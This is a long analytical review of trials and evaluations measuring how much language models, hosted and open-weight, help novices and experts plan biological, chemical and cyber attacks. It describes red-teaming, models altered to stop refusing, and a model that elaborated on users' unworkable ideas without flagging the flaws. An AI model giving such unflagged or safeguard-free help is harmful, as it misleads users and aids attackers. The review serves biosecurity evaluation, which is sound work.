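In the Active Site trial, participants had to choose suitable pieces of DNA and a suitable method before they could assemble anything. They could make both choices on a computer, so one would expect a language model to be useful. In November 2026, SecureBio and the research institute RAND published *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a study in which Rodriguez, Mak and Admans reviewed the model group's conversations and laboratory notebooks to see what people had chosen.

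| Participants with models | Number |
|---|---|
| Total | 77 |
| Requested any materials | 60 |
| Requested the right materials, by the original coding | 56 |
| Used suitable materials in their last attempt | 33 |
| Also used a suitable method | 29 |
| Succeeded | 12 |

Of the 60 people who requested materials, only 29 made a last attempt that could have worked. The other 31 would have failed even if an expert had carried out their last attempt. The original coding counted 56 people as having the right materials, and 44 of them failed, which made it look as if they knew what to do but could not do it. But many of the 56 had requested several pieces of DNA, including the right ones, and then used the wrong ones.

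This leaves 17 failures, instead of 44, that poor choices of materials or method do not explain. Rodriguez and colleagues found that the models had often given incorrect advice, so part of what looked like a lack of manual skill was a fault in the models. Users contributed by writing poor questions, which the models of 2025 handled badly. An experienced biologist would probably have asked a better question or noticed that the answer was wrong. Many novices lacked this ability, which is part of absorptive capacity. But if a later model answers poorly written questions correctly, its users will no longer need that ability.

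Of the 29 people who could have succeeded, 12 did, or 41%. Rodriguez and colleagues treat this as an upper estimate of how often the whole group would have succeeded at the practical work. The people who chose correctly were probably more careful or more able than the rest, and so more likely to do that work well. Some of the 31 would also have made a practical mistake even with the right materials. However, some of the 29 may have found the right approach late and run out of time, or received bad advice about the practical steps. With a reliable adviser from the first day, they might have done better than 41%.

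If all 60 people who requested materials had received correct advice and 41% of them had then succeeded, the model group would have had about 25 successes. That is a success rate of 32%, less than double the internet-only group's actual rate of 18%, and it is close to the best case for better advice at this one decision. It would still have changed the impression the trial gave, since DNA assembly was the only task on which the model group did worse.

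According to Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that mattered most in 2025, and they deal much better with low-quality questions. They now recommend the correct materials and method for the DNA task. Rodriguez and colleagues therefore expect that a new trial could find greater uplift. This prediction is reasonable, but the evidence covers only the models' advice, and no published trial seems to have tested the 2026 models with new novices in a laboratory. People who receive the right advice may still misunderstand it, ignore it or carry it out badly.

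Newer models also remain unreliable at some laboratory decisions. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave AI agents the records of 20 real research projects up to a point where the scientists had to choose their next experiment. The best agents, using GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the criteria for a good decision. They often interpreted earlier results well, and a one-sentence hint could show that they had the relevant knowledge. But these were open research problems, and the criteria came from one laboratory's decisions, so another good scientist might have chosen differently. A novice who follows an established procedure mostly needs help with easier decisions, on which the 2026 models have improved.

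### How a trial differs from a real attempt

Readers can easily confuse the number of novices who succeed in a trial with uplift, which is how much a model changes that number. Conditions that make success more likely do not necessarily increase uplift.

Active Site provided a working laboratory and all the materials. It also tested participants' samples professionally and divided the work into separate tasks, some simpler than they would be in practice. Someone without these advantages would succeed less often. The effect on uplift is less clear. A model could help its user decide what to buy and how to set up a laboratory, and the trial did not measure that help. But if the user cannot obtain a necessary material, better advice would not help, and the trial would overstate what a model adds.

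Participants also did not have to hide their work. Secrecy would have lowered their chance of success, and the trial imposed only one of its constraints, by not letting either group ask another person for help. The internet-only group is therefore a fair comparison for someone who must work entirely alone. The trial probably overstates uplift for a student who can ask a supervisor innocent-sounding questions, since that student already has a patient adviser.

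Low motivation does not obviously explain the results. Participants received an hourly wage and a bonus for completing the study, and they attended 37 of the 39 sessions on average. But they could not study at home, and everyone stopped after eight weeks. A determined person might continue for years, which would raise the success rate with or without a model. If models mainly save time, as the cell culture results suggest, patient people without them would eventually catch up, and the trial overstates the lasting benefit. If models help people past obstacles they could not otherwise overcome, a longer trial would find more uplift.

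The participants' limited skill with AI probably led the trial to understate what models could do. Their training lasted only four hours, and 40% of the model group never uploaded an image, although a photograph of a failed experiment might have helped to diagnose it. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting such studies, is based partly on interviews with specialists. Many had noticed participants using AI less than researchers expected, though some had seen people rely on it too much. Most thought that participants should have training or experience with AI if a study aims to measure a model's maximum effect. However, using AI more is not enough by itself. In the Active Site trial, people who used models heavily were no more successful at cell culture than people who used them lightly.

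The age of the models is a clearer reason to think the trial underestimates how much current models would help beginners. Most of the trial took place before GPT-5 came out, and several generations of models have followed. However, the trial overestimates how much the open-weight models of the time would have helped. Participants used the best hosted models with their filters off, and anything they could have downloaded in the summer of 2025 would probably have been weaker.

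Active Site excluded anyone with substantial laboratory experience from its trial, so the results provide little evidence about people with more experience. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, notes that uplift may depend on what users already know, and that experts in neighbouring fields may use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge. The trial may therefore understate the uplift for a biology graduate who lacks one technique, or overstate it if the graduate could have learned the technique from a textbook.

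An average can also hide the people who matter most, because trials are good at detecting moderate benefits to many people but bad at detecting large benefits to a few. If a model enabled one novice in 100 to do something dangerous that they could not otherwise have done, a group of 77 would have a 46% chance of including no such person. Even if the group did include one, a single extra success would look like luck.

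No trial can remove all of these differences, because nobody can ethically ask volunteers to build a weapon. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) recommends using harmless substitute tasks and checking how closely they resemble the real ones. The virus in the Active Site trial was fairly simple to produce. Participants' performance is better evidence about general laboratory skills than about any particular attack.

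### Results that arrive after the release

Luca Righetti, who helped run the Active Site trial, drew several lessons from it in an essay for METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. A laboratory trial takes months to prepare and weeks to run, while a company may have only days between finishing a model and deploying it. Four leading models were released during the trial. The work took four people more than a year and cost $1.9 million, less than the estimated cost of one prominent set of biology test questions. Righetti thinks a shortage of people who can run such trials is a bigger obstacle than money.

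He proposes running laboratory trials about twice a year and using quicker tests for each model in between. If a trial found a serious problem, the company could tighten its safeguards. He acknowledges that this reasoning fails for releases that cannot be reversed, which include every open-weight release.

Trials of hosted models could still give some warning, because open-weight models tend to reach the same abilities several months later. A trial of the best hosted model in January might indicate what open-weight models will be able to do in the autumn. But the results would have to be published quickly. Active Site finished its trial in August 2025 and published the results in February 2026, when most of the lead time had probably passed.

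For *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies* (2026), Paskov, Wei and colleagues interviewed 16 people experienced in running uplift trials and found that the pace of change causes difficulties throughout. Models change during a study, users become more skilled, and the baseline shifts. An Internet-only control was a natural comparison in 2023, but search engines now show AI-written answers, which Active Site had to block. People without any AI are becoming an artificial control group, and comparing against them measures the total effect of AI, not the effect of one more release. Paskov and colleagues report that researchers are starting to share standard tasks and keep fixed versions of their test systems so that later trials can be compared with earlier ones.

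Another solution is to give different participants different models. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which every participant had eight hours to make the same program run faster, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight. The task was in software, where researchers can measure progress quickly and cheaply, and the result is not evidence about laboratory skills. But the design is well suited to decisions about releasing open weights. If one group used the new model and another used the best model already available for download, the difference between their results would directly measure the uplift the release adds. Righetti says that adding another model to a laboratory trial is straightforward once the participants are in place, though each additional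 group would need enough people to produce more than a handful of successes.

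## Trials of planning and knowledge, from beginners to experts

Laboratory trials are slow and expensive, and so far they have tested only novices. Trials that ask people to answer questions or write a plan, which specialists then mark, are much cheaper, and researchers have run them with a wider range of people, from English graduates to biologists with doctorates. These trials measure what people can find or work out with a model, but not whether they could do the work itself.

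### The first studies

Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues (2023), in *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access*, compared Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta, with a copy altered to stop it refusing dangerous requests. Seventeen people, from complete non-experts to biology graduate students, asked both models openly malicious questions for one to three hours. The original almost always refused, while the copy nearly always tried to answer. Nobody obtained all the information on the researchers' checklist, though one participant came close.

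The trial had no internet-only control group, so it could not show how much further the participants got than they would have with a search engine. Gopal and colleagues said their claim was about how easily people could get the information, not whether it was available elsewhere. That claim is reasonable, but testing it also requires a control group.

Two studies published in January 2024 had control groups. In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, Mouton, Lucas and Guest of RAND randomly assigned 15 small teams to plan an attack on paper, using either the internet alone or the internet and a language model. Expert ratings of the plans did not differ significantly (P = 0.64), but a comparison of 15 teams could have detected only a very large difference. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* tested 50 biologists with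 doctorates and 50 students, some with GPT-4 and some without. On a ten-point scale, accuracy was 0.88 points higher with the model for the biologists and 0.25 points higher for the students, but neither difference was statistically significant. Both studies tested models from 2023, so they are weak evidence of what current models add.

### Beginners with the models of 2025

The largest gains for beginners appear in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, by Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026). They tested 57 people with little or no experience of biological experiments on eight sets of difficult questions and computer tasks, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten participants, with backgrounds such as English, film and psychology, answered the knowledge questions, alternating between access to several leading hosted models and access to only the internet. The other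 47 could program, and each usually did one coding task, with or without models.

After statistical adjustment, novices were right about 5% of the time without models and just over 17% of the time with them, which makes them about 3.4 times as accurate with models. Zhang and colleagues describe them as 4.16 times as accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is an odds ratio. By either measure, the gain is far larger than any Active Site saw in the laboratory with models of about the same age.

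Novices with models also beat experts without them on three of the four tests that experts had taken. On a test of practical virology, for example, novices with models scored 28%, experts 22%, and novices without models 5%. But the experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question and the novices had up to 90, so the result doesn't show that novices would match experts given the same time and tools.

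Models made no measurable difference to the 13-hour task: people scored 53% with them and 58% without. The researchers had given everyone the key scientific paper at the start, and they suspect that this removed the need to search for it. If so, much of the models' benefit on the other tasks may have come from finding relevant knowledge, because a model that mainly made difficult material easier to learn should also have helped people understand the paper. The evidence is weak, since only about 15 people attempted the task and the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions.

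About nine in ten participants with models gave no sign that safeguards had caused them difficulty. If that is accurate, an open-weight model of equal ability would have offered these beginners little they could not get from a hosted one. However, the figure comes from participants' written notes, and they may not have recorded every refusal. Anthropic has since added stricter biology filters to its models.

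### Correct answers that users missed

On most of the tests, the models alone scored higher than the novices using them. The best model scored 49% on a test of molecular biology techniques, while novices with models scored 25%. On LAB-Bench, a set of questions about practical biology research, the scores were 61% and 42%. A participant who copied all of the best model's answers on the molecular biology test would have scored about twice the group's average.

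This gap is direct evidence about absorptive capacity. Both groups answered the same questions and had access to a model that could often answer them, so much of the gap must come from how people used it. Some probably asked poor questions, while others received a correct answer and did not recognise it. Most participants (83%) tried to check what the models told them, and about half expressed uncertainty when comparing different models' answers. Even sensible checking may lead a person who doesn't know the field to reject the right answer and keep the wrong one. Zhang and colleagues found that novices who deferred more to the models tended to do better.

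Part of the gap comes from comparing novices with the best model, which participants could not have identified in advance. Not every test showed a gap. Novices scored about the same as the average model on a test about handling human pathogens. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions, they scored 28% and the best model scored 21%.

The gap offers less protection than it seems to, since a user can close much of it by trusting the model, which requires no knowledge of biology. But a wrong answer that would do no harm in a test can waste weeks of work in a real project, and the best model was still wrong on about half of the molecular biology questions. The user therefore has to know when to trust it. Participants were poor at this, and those with models were right only about 45% of the time even when they said they were completely certain.

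Writing a plan is harder than answering separate questions, because its parts have to fit together. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* describes a trial in which Amazon asked 527 people with limited scientific training to plan fictional chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. Some used only the internet, some had an unreleased Amazon model from the start, and some used the model to revise a plan they had written without it. The specialists who marked the plans did not know which had involved the model.

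Amazon counted uplift as material only if the model significantly improved both new and revised plans, by at least 10% of the marking scale. Only the radiological plans met this standard, and the biological plans showed the least uplift. In the chemical domain, specialists rated the instruction as at least equal to an expert's in 69% of the model-assisted cases, yet the plans did not improve enough to count. This would be expected if many users could not turn good instruction into a good plan. But the standard was strict, and the model may still have helped where it was not met. After Amazon retrained the model and updated its filters, repeat tests no longer found material uplift.

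### Trials with trained biologists

Few developers test their models on people. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) credited only one of seven developers, Anthropic, with a controlled trial of this kind. The other six included DeepSeek, Meta and Zhipu AI, all of which have published model weights. Anthropic's trial had groups of 8 to 10 people, who spent up to two days drafting a plan.

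Anthropic's trials are relevant to open weights even though its models are hosted, because participants generally use a version without the safeguards. A determined user would have roughly the same thing if an open-weight model of the same ability existed.

In April 2026, Anthropic published results for Claude Mythos Preview in the model's system card, the report that accompanies a new model. Biologists with doctorates but no background in weapons or biodefence had 16 hours to write a complete laboratory protocol for a difficult, already published virology procedure. Specialists marked the protocols out of 96 points and checked for 18 critical failures, any of which would have stopped the procedure from working.

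Protocols written with Mythos Preview earned an average of 0.64 of the available points, and those written with only the internet earned 0.37. The difference was statistically significant, although the groups had only 12 and 6 members. Nobody produced a complete protocol, and even the best one had two critical failures. The Mythos Preview group averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for a third group that used the earlier Claude Opus 4.6.

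A protocol can earn most of the points and still have no chance of working, which is how the score could rise from 0.37 to 0.64 without producing a single usable result. But a small drop in the average number of failures can make a flawless protocol much more likely. If all 18 failures were equally likely and independent, about 1 protocol in 3,700 would have none at an average of 6.6 failures, about 1 in 140 at 4.3, and about 1 in 7 at 1.8, the level that Anthropic treats as notable. Real failures are probably not independent, since a careful person avoids several at once, but the calculation shows how quickly flawless protocols could become more common with further improvement.

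Anthropic also ran the model five times without a human. These runs averaged 4.0 critical failures, about as many as the biologists had when using it. Unlike the novices in Zhang and colleagues' trial, the biologists seem to have obtained most of what the model could provide, as absorptive capacity theory would predict for trained people. But they did not improve much on what it did alone. Five runs are very few, however, and the two trials used different tasks and models.

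In a second trial, ten similar biologists used the model to devise a catastrophic scenario. Graders found no plan that was both greatly improved by the model and likely to succeed. They noticed that the model sometimes elaborated on a participant's idea without flagging that it was unworkable. Experts in the relevant fields had consistently constructed largely feasible scenarios, which suggests that the biologists lacked judgement that the model did not supply.

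Later system cards from 2026 describe stronger models with similar weaknesses. In June, Anthropic described a trial of Claude Mythos 5 in which seven chemists with doctorates used the model and three had only the internet. Anthropic reported significant uplift, though the control group was very small. Five teams, each made up of a biologist, an operational expert and an experienced user of language models, wrote plans for a catastrophic biological scenario, and every plan had critical gaps.

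The September card for Claude Mythos 5.1 covers red-teaming, in which people probe a model for dangerous abilities. Participants included specialists in biology and chemistry and some of Anthropic's own research fellows in science and engineering. The fellows' plans were only marginally feasible. Users who knew how to challenge the model caught more of its errors, while others carried the errors into their plans.

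Human trials this small depend heavily on a few people's judgement. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* points out that Anthropic's conclusion may rest on fewer than ten experts, only three of whom assessed help with chemical weapons. Two of those three rated the model as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and the third gave it zero.

Despite the flawed plans, Anthropic says in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* that Fable 5, the version of Mythos 5 with added filters, could give a malicious actor significant uplift. This is compatible with the trial results, because a model can bring people much closer to a workable plan even if they don't reach one.

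### Who gains more

The answer depends on whether one counts points gained or compares each person's score with what it was before. These are the results for novices in Zhang and colleagues' trial and for biologists in the Mythos Preview protocol trial:

| | Without a model | With a model | Gain in percentage points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 5% | 17% | 12 | 3.4 |
| Biologists with doctorates | 37% | 64% | 27 | 1.7 |

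The biologists gained more in absolute terms, although the novices' relative gain was larger. Someone who starts near zero can easily double or triple a score, so the novices' ratio makes their improvement look larger than it was. The two trials also used different tasks, models and marking schemes. OpenAI's 2024 study gave biologists and students the same model and tasks, and the biologists again gained more points, though both groups' gains could have been due to chance.

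The pattern fits a model that both provides more knowledge and makes it easier to learn. In the invented example from earlier, a trained user absorbed 80 units of knowledge and a beginner absorbed 10. If the available knowledge doubles and learning also becomes easier, the trained user absorbs 180 and the beginner 100. The trained user gains 100 units and the beginner 90, but the beginner's total rises tenfold while the trained user's slightly more than doubles. Neither change alone would have produced this pattern.

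Anthropic also tested how far a model can help people trained in a neighbouring field. The task was to protect a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Six biologists with doctorates, three of them specialists in plant disease, each worked for 16 hours with a partner skilled at using language models. All the teams had Mythos 5. Two of the three teams with generalist biologists outperformed all three specialist teams on scientific quality and feasibility. Graders estimated that the teams' work would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI.

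When Anthropic repeated the exercise with Mythos 5.1, two specialist teams did slightly better than three generalist teams. The graders could not reliably tell which submissions came from specialists, but the specialists noticed some technical problems that the model had missed. The two exercises suggest that a strong model removes much of the difference between a specialist and another good biologist. But every team used a model, so nobody knows how large the difference would have been without one. The skilled partners may also have contributed a good deal, and people with malicious intentions might not have such partners.

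Several of the experts who tested Mythos Preview for Anthropic independently concluded that the model helps most where the user knows least, but one warned that people may just find it harder to notice mistakes outside their own field. Researchers can't settle this by asking users how much a model helped them, so they need to grade the users' work.

None of these measures shows how many more people could succeed. A novice who goes from 5% to 17% has learned a lot but will still get most decisions wrong. A biologist who already has nearly everything needed could succeed after a much smaller improvement, but there are far fewer biologists than novices.

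### What a graded plan can show

In Zahra and George's terms, a written plan is evidence only of potential absorptive capacity. Anthropic notes that there would still be a significant gap between writing a protocol with a perfect score and carrying it out.

The marks are also predictions of what would work, and the graders may share the authors' mistaken assumptions. Anthropic acknowledges that it could not test whether the biological designs from its trials would work.

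Graded plans can also understate people's ability. Participants in these trials had to produce a finished document within hours or days, whereas someone in a laboratory could discover a mistake and correct it. A plan with three critical failures would fail on the first attempt, but it might be a good enough start for someone who could recognise what had gone wrong, which a beginner might never do.

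Researchers disagree about how much a good written plan leaves out. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that safety assessments rely too heavily on tacit knowledge as a barrier. If they are right, a correct plan brings its author close to real capability. Their examples include a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses. His case shows that a determined individual can sometimes manage difficult practical work, but Aum Shinrikyo's experience is a reason not to assume that success in chemistry would carry over to biology.

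The novice trials allow a rough comparison of knowledge with practice. With models from mid-2025, novices' accuracy on desk tasks more than tripled, while the best estimate for a typical laboratory task was an increase of about 1.4 times. Lack of manual skill does not explain all of this difference. Many of Active Site's participants failed at DNA assembly because they had chosen the wrong materials or method, and novices usually got desk tasks wrong even with models.

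The only results for trained people come from desk tasks. No published trial seems to have compared experienced biologists with and without a model in a laboratory, even though they have practical skills that novices lack and seem to make better use of a model's answers. Researchers could make such a trial safe and hard enough by choosing a harmless technique from outside the participants' field. Hardly any of the evidence on planning and knowledge comes from open-weight models. Apart from Gopal and colleagues' study, the trials described here tested hosted or unreleased models.

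## Tests of open-weight models and what it takes to use them

Most tests of open-weight models involve no human users. Researchers give a model questions or computer tasks and score what it produces, which is quick enough to do before a release. The score is a guide to what a user could get from the model, but users differ in how much of that they can use.

### OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss

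Developers who published weights used to report how often their model refused dangerous requests. That figure describes only the model as released, and anyone who downloads the weights can change the model. For *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, OpenAI trained a nearly finished version of gpt-oss-120b to be as capable as possible in biology and in cybersecurity. The company wanted to know how dangerous the model could become, and whether it would be more dangerous than what people could already get elsewhere.

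OpenAI assumed an adversary with machine-learning expertise, specialised data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars. Few criminals or terrorists have all of these, and OpenAI noted that a novice probably could not have put together some of the biology data. The study therefore estimates an upper limit, well above what a typical malicious user could achieve.

The training raised the model's scores on several biology tests. The model did well on written questions but remained worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, even though OpenAI had created training examples for that task. Beginners in a laboratory badly need help finding such mistakes. OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company had judged to be below its "High" risk level, scored one point lower than the trained model on one test and higher on all the others. On four further tests from SecureBio,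 the trained model scored about the same as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points higher than the open-weight DeepSeek R1-0528.

In cybersecurity the training made little difference, and o3 stayed ahead. On simulated networks, none of the models completed any task without hints. OpenAI attributed most of the failures to general weaknesses, such as poor time management, trouble with tools and giving up on promising approaches too soon. It also estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional-level hacking puzzle to solve three-quarters of them. Someone searching a copy of a program for flaws could make that many attempts, but an intruder on a live system would risk discovery.

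OpenAI concluded that releasing gpt-oss would add only a small risk, and this contributed to its decision to publish the weights. The comparison with other open-weight models probably overstates what gpt-oss added, because OpenAI did not give those models the same training. But the training data were limited and the tools simple, so a better-equipped adversary might have got more out of the model. The outside tests are useful because OpenAI set the "High" threshold itself and wanted to release the model.

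The study was reassuring largely because the models of 2025 were weak. OpenAI expected that even small open-weight models could reach its "High" level if progress continued at a similar pace.

### Newer models and the lag behind closed ones

Many stronger open-weight models have come out since August 2025. Lambert's (2026) timeline in *Open Language Models* includes GLM-5, GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 from Zhipu AI and Kimi K3 from Moonshot, both Chinese companies. Moonshot has since released Kimi K3.1 Pro, and the American company Reflection has released Beam.

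Researchers usually express the gap between open and closed models as a lag, the time since a closed model first reached the same score. Epoch AI, a research institute, measures it with an index of general capability. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses the length of tasks models can complete. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) calculates the lag of individual models in days. *How far behind are open models?* separates tests with public questions from those with private ones.

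Two of the estimates concern cybersecurity. Barry's *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months* uses an Epoch index of hacking ability. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its own tests for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026.

| What the researchers compared | Lag |
|---|---|
| General capability (Epoch index, January to May 2026) | 4 months on average |
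| General capability (Raschka, 3 December 2026) | 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro, 177 for Amazon Ergo |
| Length of tasks (Mozilla) | About 4.4 months |
| Tests with public questions | 4 to 6 months |
| Tests with private questions | 8 to 10 months |
| Separate hacking tasks (AISI) | 4 months for GLM-5.2 |
| Simulated network attack (AISI) | Just under 7 months for GLM-5.2 |
| Hacking ability (Epoch index, October 2026) | 6 to 7 months for GLM-5.3 |

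The lag may be longer on private questions because some developers tune their models to public tests, or because the public questions end up in the training data. If so, the shortest estimates in the table are too short.

A lag of a few months can also mean a small or a large difference in ability, depending on how fast closed models are improving. In Mozilla's data, the length of task that closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months. A lag of 4.4 months then means the best closed model can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as the best open one. If the doubling time fell to three months and the lag stayed the same, the ratio would be nearly 2.8.

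AISI tested the models on 70 separate tasks, ranging from ones a technically minded beginner could do to ones requiring more than ten years' experience. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier, at every level of difficulty. AISI had measured lags of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025, so the gap had narrowed.

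The models also attempted "The Last Ones", a 32-step simulated attack on a company network that AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 stalled at around step 11. AISI could not tell whether the model lacked the hacking ability or could not keep a long plan going, and it considers this result weaker evidence than the results on the separate tasks.

In April 2026, two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest advances in hacking ability that AISI had recorded. AISI cautions that its estimate of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones does not predict whether they will match these advances as quickly. Kimi K3, an open-weight model released in July, had not matched them. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint evaluation by AISI and CAISI, an American government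 body, found it significantly weaker than the newest closed models. Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 steps of a 32-step attack, while the best American models averaged 28.5.

### Leaving dangerous material out of training

A developer can try to make an open-weight model less useful to attackers by leaving certain material out of its training data. OpenAI tried this with gpt-oss by filtering out hazardous biological material and cutting several biology-related datasets by about half.

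To see what difference reducing gpt-oss's biology data made, OpenAI compared it with o4-mini, a closed model whose biology data it had not reduced in this way. The two models performed about equally well on biology tests.

OpenAI concluded that filtering had not brought easy gains. The result may also mean that an adversary could not quickly improve gpt-oss by training it on more biology data.

Leaving material out of the training data still has an advantage over teaching a model to refuse, because a user who wants the missing knowledge has to find it and train the model on it. That takes skill and money, which less-resourced actors are least likely to have. But the advantage is small if a model does almost as well without the material, as gpt-oss seems to have done.

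### Hardware, skill and money

The main hardware requirement is memory, because a computer has to hold the weights while it runs the model. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Beam has about 501 billion parameters. They take up about 500 gigabytes at one byte each, or 250 if stored less precisely at half a byte each. A top graphics card for home computers has around 32 gigabytes, so even the compressed version would need at least eight cards. At half a byte per parameter, Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, would need about 1,400 gigabytes, while the smaller version of gpt-oss, with about 20 billion, would need only 10, which a good laptop can provide.

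Someone with an ordinary computer therefore has to use a smaller, weaker model. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a finding from August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the best models' test scores within a year of their release. If this still holds, a home computer can now run a model that scores about as well as those in the Active Site trial. However, small models may know fewer of the obscure facts that specialised work requires.

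Running a small model takes little more skill than installing an application. To run one of the largest, a person has to rent suitable machines, split the model across several processors and keep the software working. An experienced programmer could do this, perhaps with another AI model's help, but many people who have never managed a server would fail.

Commercial hosting services remove most of these difficulties. The host runs the model on its own machines, and customers send requests over the internet and pay by the token, a unit of text somewhat shorter than a word. In AISI's comparison, a simulated attack that used 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Anthropic's closed models Opus 4.5 and 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. On separate hacking tasks that Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 both always solved, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 a task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. On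 those that Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro both always solved, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 a task and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28. These figures are based on the developers' advertised prices, and other hosts may charge more or less.

Getting advice from a model costs even less. At GLM-5.2's average price in the simulated attack, a beginner who used a million tokens every day for eight weeks would pay about $26. Money is therefore very unlikely to limit someone who only wants a model to answer questions.

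OpenAI notes in its study of gpt-oss that many open-weight models have publicly available versions that were altered to no longer refuse requests. A person who downloads one needs none of the machine-learning skill that went into altering it. Training a model for greater ability in a particular field is much harder, and most of the million dollars OpenAI assumed would go toward that.

The different ways of using an open-weight model compare roughly as follows:

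| Way of using the model | Skill | Money | Who could notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model at home | Installing an application | A good home computer | Nobody |
| Large model on rented machines | Running servers | Rent for whole machines, busy or idle | The rental company, to a limited extent |
| Large model through a host | Typing requests | Often a few dollars | The host |
| Training a model for greater ability | Machine learning, plus knowledge of the field | $1 million or more in OpenAI's scenario | Any company that rents out the computers |

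People with the least skill and money can't easily get both a strong model and complete privacy. If they use a host, they again depend on a company that could monitor their requests and close their accounts, although it may choose not to. This barrier to misuse is temporary, because in about a year a home computer will probably be able to run a model as capable as one that needs a data centre today.

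### How models answer terrorists' questions

Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation that works against terrorists' use of the internet, published the results of a pilot benchmark in July 2026. It sent harmful requests to 27 models, 23 of them open-weight, and graded nearly 2,500 answers. About a third gave more help with making a weapon or planning an attack than an ordinary web search would.

The two safest models in the pilot were Anthropic's Claude, which is closed, and Falcon3, which is open-weight. Two altered open-weight models that third parties had made publicly available complied with 89% and 100% of the requests. The pilot suggests that developers of open-weight models can train them to refuse as well as developers of closed models can, but that this training has little effect on users who choose an altered copy.

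Models refused about 80% of requests about explosives, but complied with about two-thirds of those about operational security, planning and autonomous operations. An inexperienced group lacks skill in planning and secrecy, among other things, and the models seem to refuse help with these less often than they refuse technical instructions. But published advice on planning and secrecy is much easier to find than technical instructions, so the models' answers may add less than the refusal rates suggest.

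The benchmark usefully compares models' answers with web searches, which many tests do not do. But graders judged the answers, and nobody tried to use them, so the results do not measure how much better a person would have done with a model's help. The pilot also covered only 26 of the 152 kinds of misuse the organisation had identified. It allowed no follow-up questions, so a persistent user might have obtained more.

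### Beam and the moving baseline

Besides testing Beam on questions, Reflection recruited 20 participants without a scientific or technical education and gave them five hours to plan the laboratory reconstruction of a dangerous virus, using only an AI model. Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3, which was already available for download. A specialist marked the plans.

| | Beam | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
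| Participants | 10 | 10 |
| Scored zero | 9 | 8 |
| Median score | 0 | 0 |
| Mean score | 0.4 | 6.6 |

The difference was not statistically significant, and one Kimi K3 user, who scored 56, earned about 85% of that group's points. Reflection concluded that neither model gives novices material help with biological weapons.

This is stronger than the results allow for Kimi K3. The trial had no internet-only control group, so it could not measure uplift directly, but the scores do limit how large the uplift could have been. Nobody can score below zero, so within this group Beam cannot have raised the average by more than 0.4 points. The limit for Kimi K3 is 6.6 points, nearly all of it from one person who may have been unusually able, or unusually good at using the model. Even if one beginner in ten could do as well as that person with either model, a group of ten would have a 35% chance of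 including no such beginner, so Beam may be no safer than Kimi K3.

Beam did much better when it answered questions itself. It scored 52% on a test of practical virology, where experts scored 21%, and 48.5% on a test of molecular biology, where the reference score for experts was 33%. Reflection compared 13 open-weight models on the molecular biology test, and seven outscored Beam. The best hosted model in Zhang and colleagues' trial with novices scored 49% on a similar test in 2025. A person can now download a model that scores at least as high on this kind of test as the models that more than tripled novices' accuracy.

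Yet nearly everyone in Reflection's trial scored zero. Participants earned credit only for stages that a specialist judged adequate, and they had to work out which questions to ask. A model that can answer most of an expert's questions may still be of little use to someone who does not know what to ask. The plans were also so poor that any difference between the two models would have been hard to detect.

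Reflection rated Beam's biological risk as "Limited" based on these results and its tests of the model alone. The rating means that Beam does not materially add to the threat from comparable open-weight models. OpenAI had reached much the same conclusion about gpt-oss fifteen months earlier, when it compared gpt-oss with three other open-weight models. Reflection's comparison covered twelve, including gpt-oss.

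Each developer compared its model with a stronger set of competitors than the previous developer had. Suppose the Kimi K3 user's score of 56 was no accident, and the next open-weight model helps one beginner in ten equally well. Its developer could compare it with Kimi K3 and correctly report no added risk. But if no beginner could have scored 56 with web search alone, the total effect of open-weight models on beginners would be substantial, and neither developer's comparison would have measured it.

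Reflection could have made a first estimate of the total effect by adding ten participants who had only web search. In its gpt-oss study, OpenAI recommended that developers consider this absolute level of risk as well as the difference from existing models.

### When the model does the work itself

The participants in Reflection's trial had to understand the model's answers and turn them into a plan. An AI agent, a model that can use software and act on the results without further instructions, may make this unnecessary. If an agent can carry out a whole task, its user needs only enough absorptive capacity to describe the goal.

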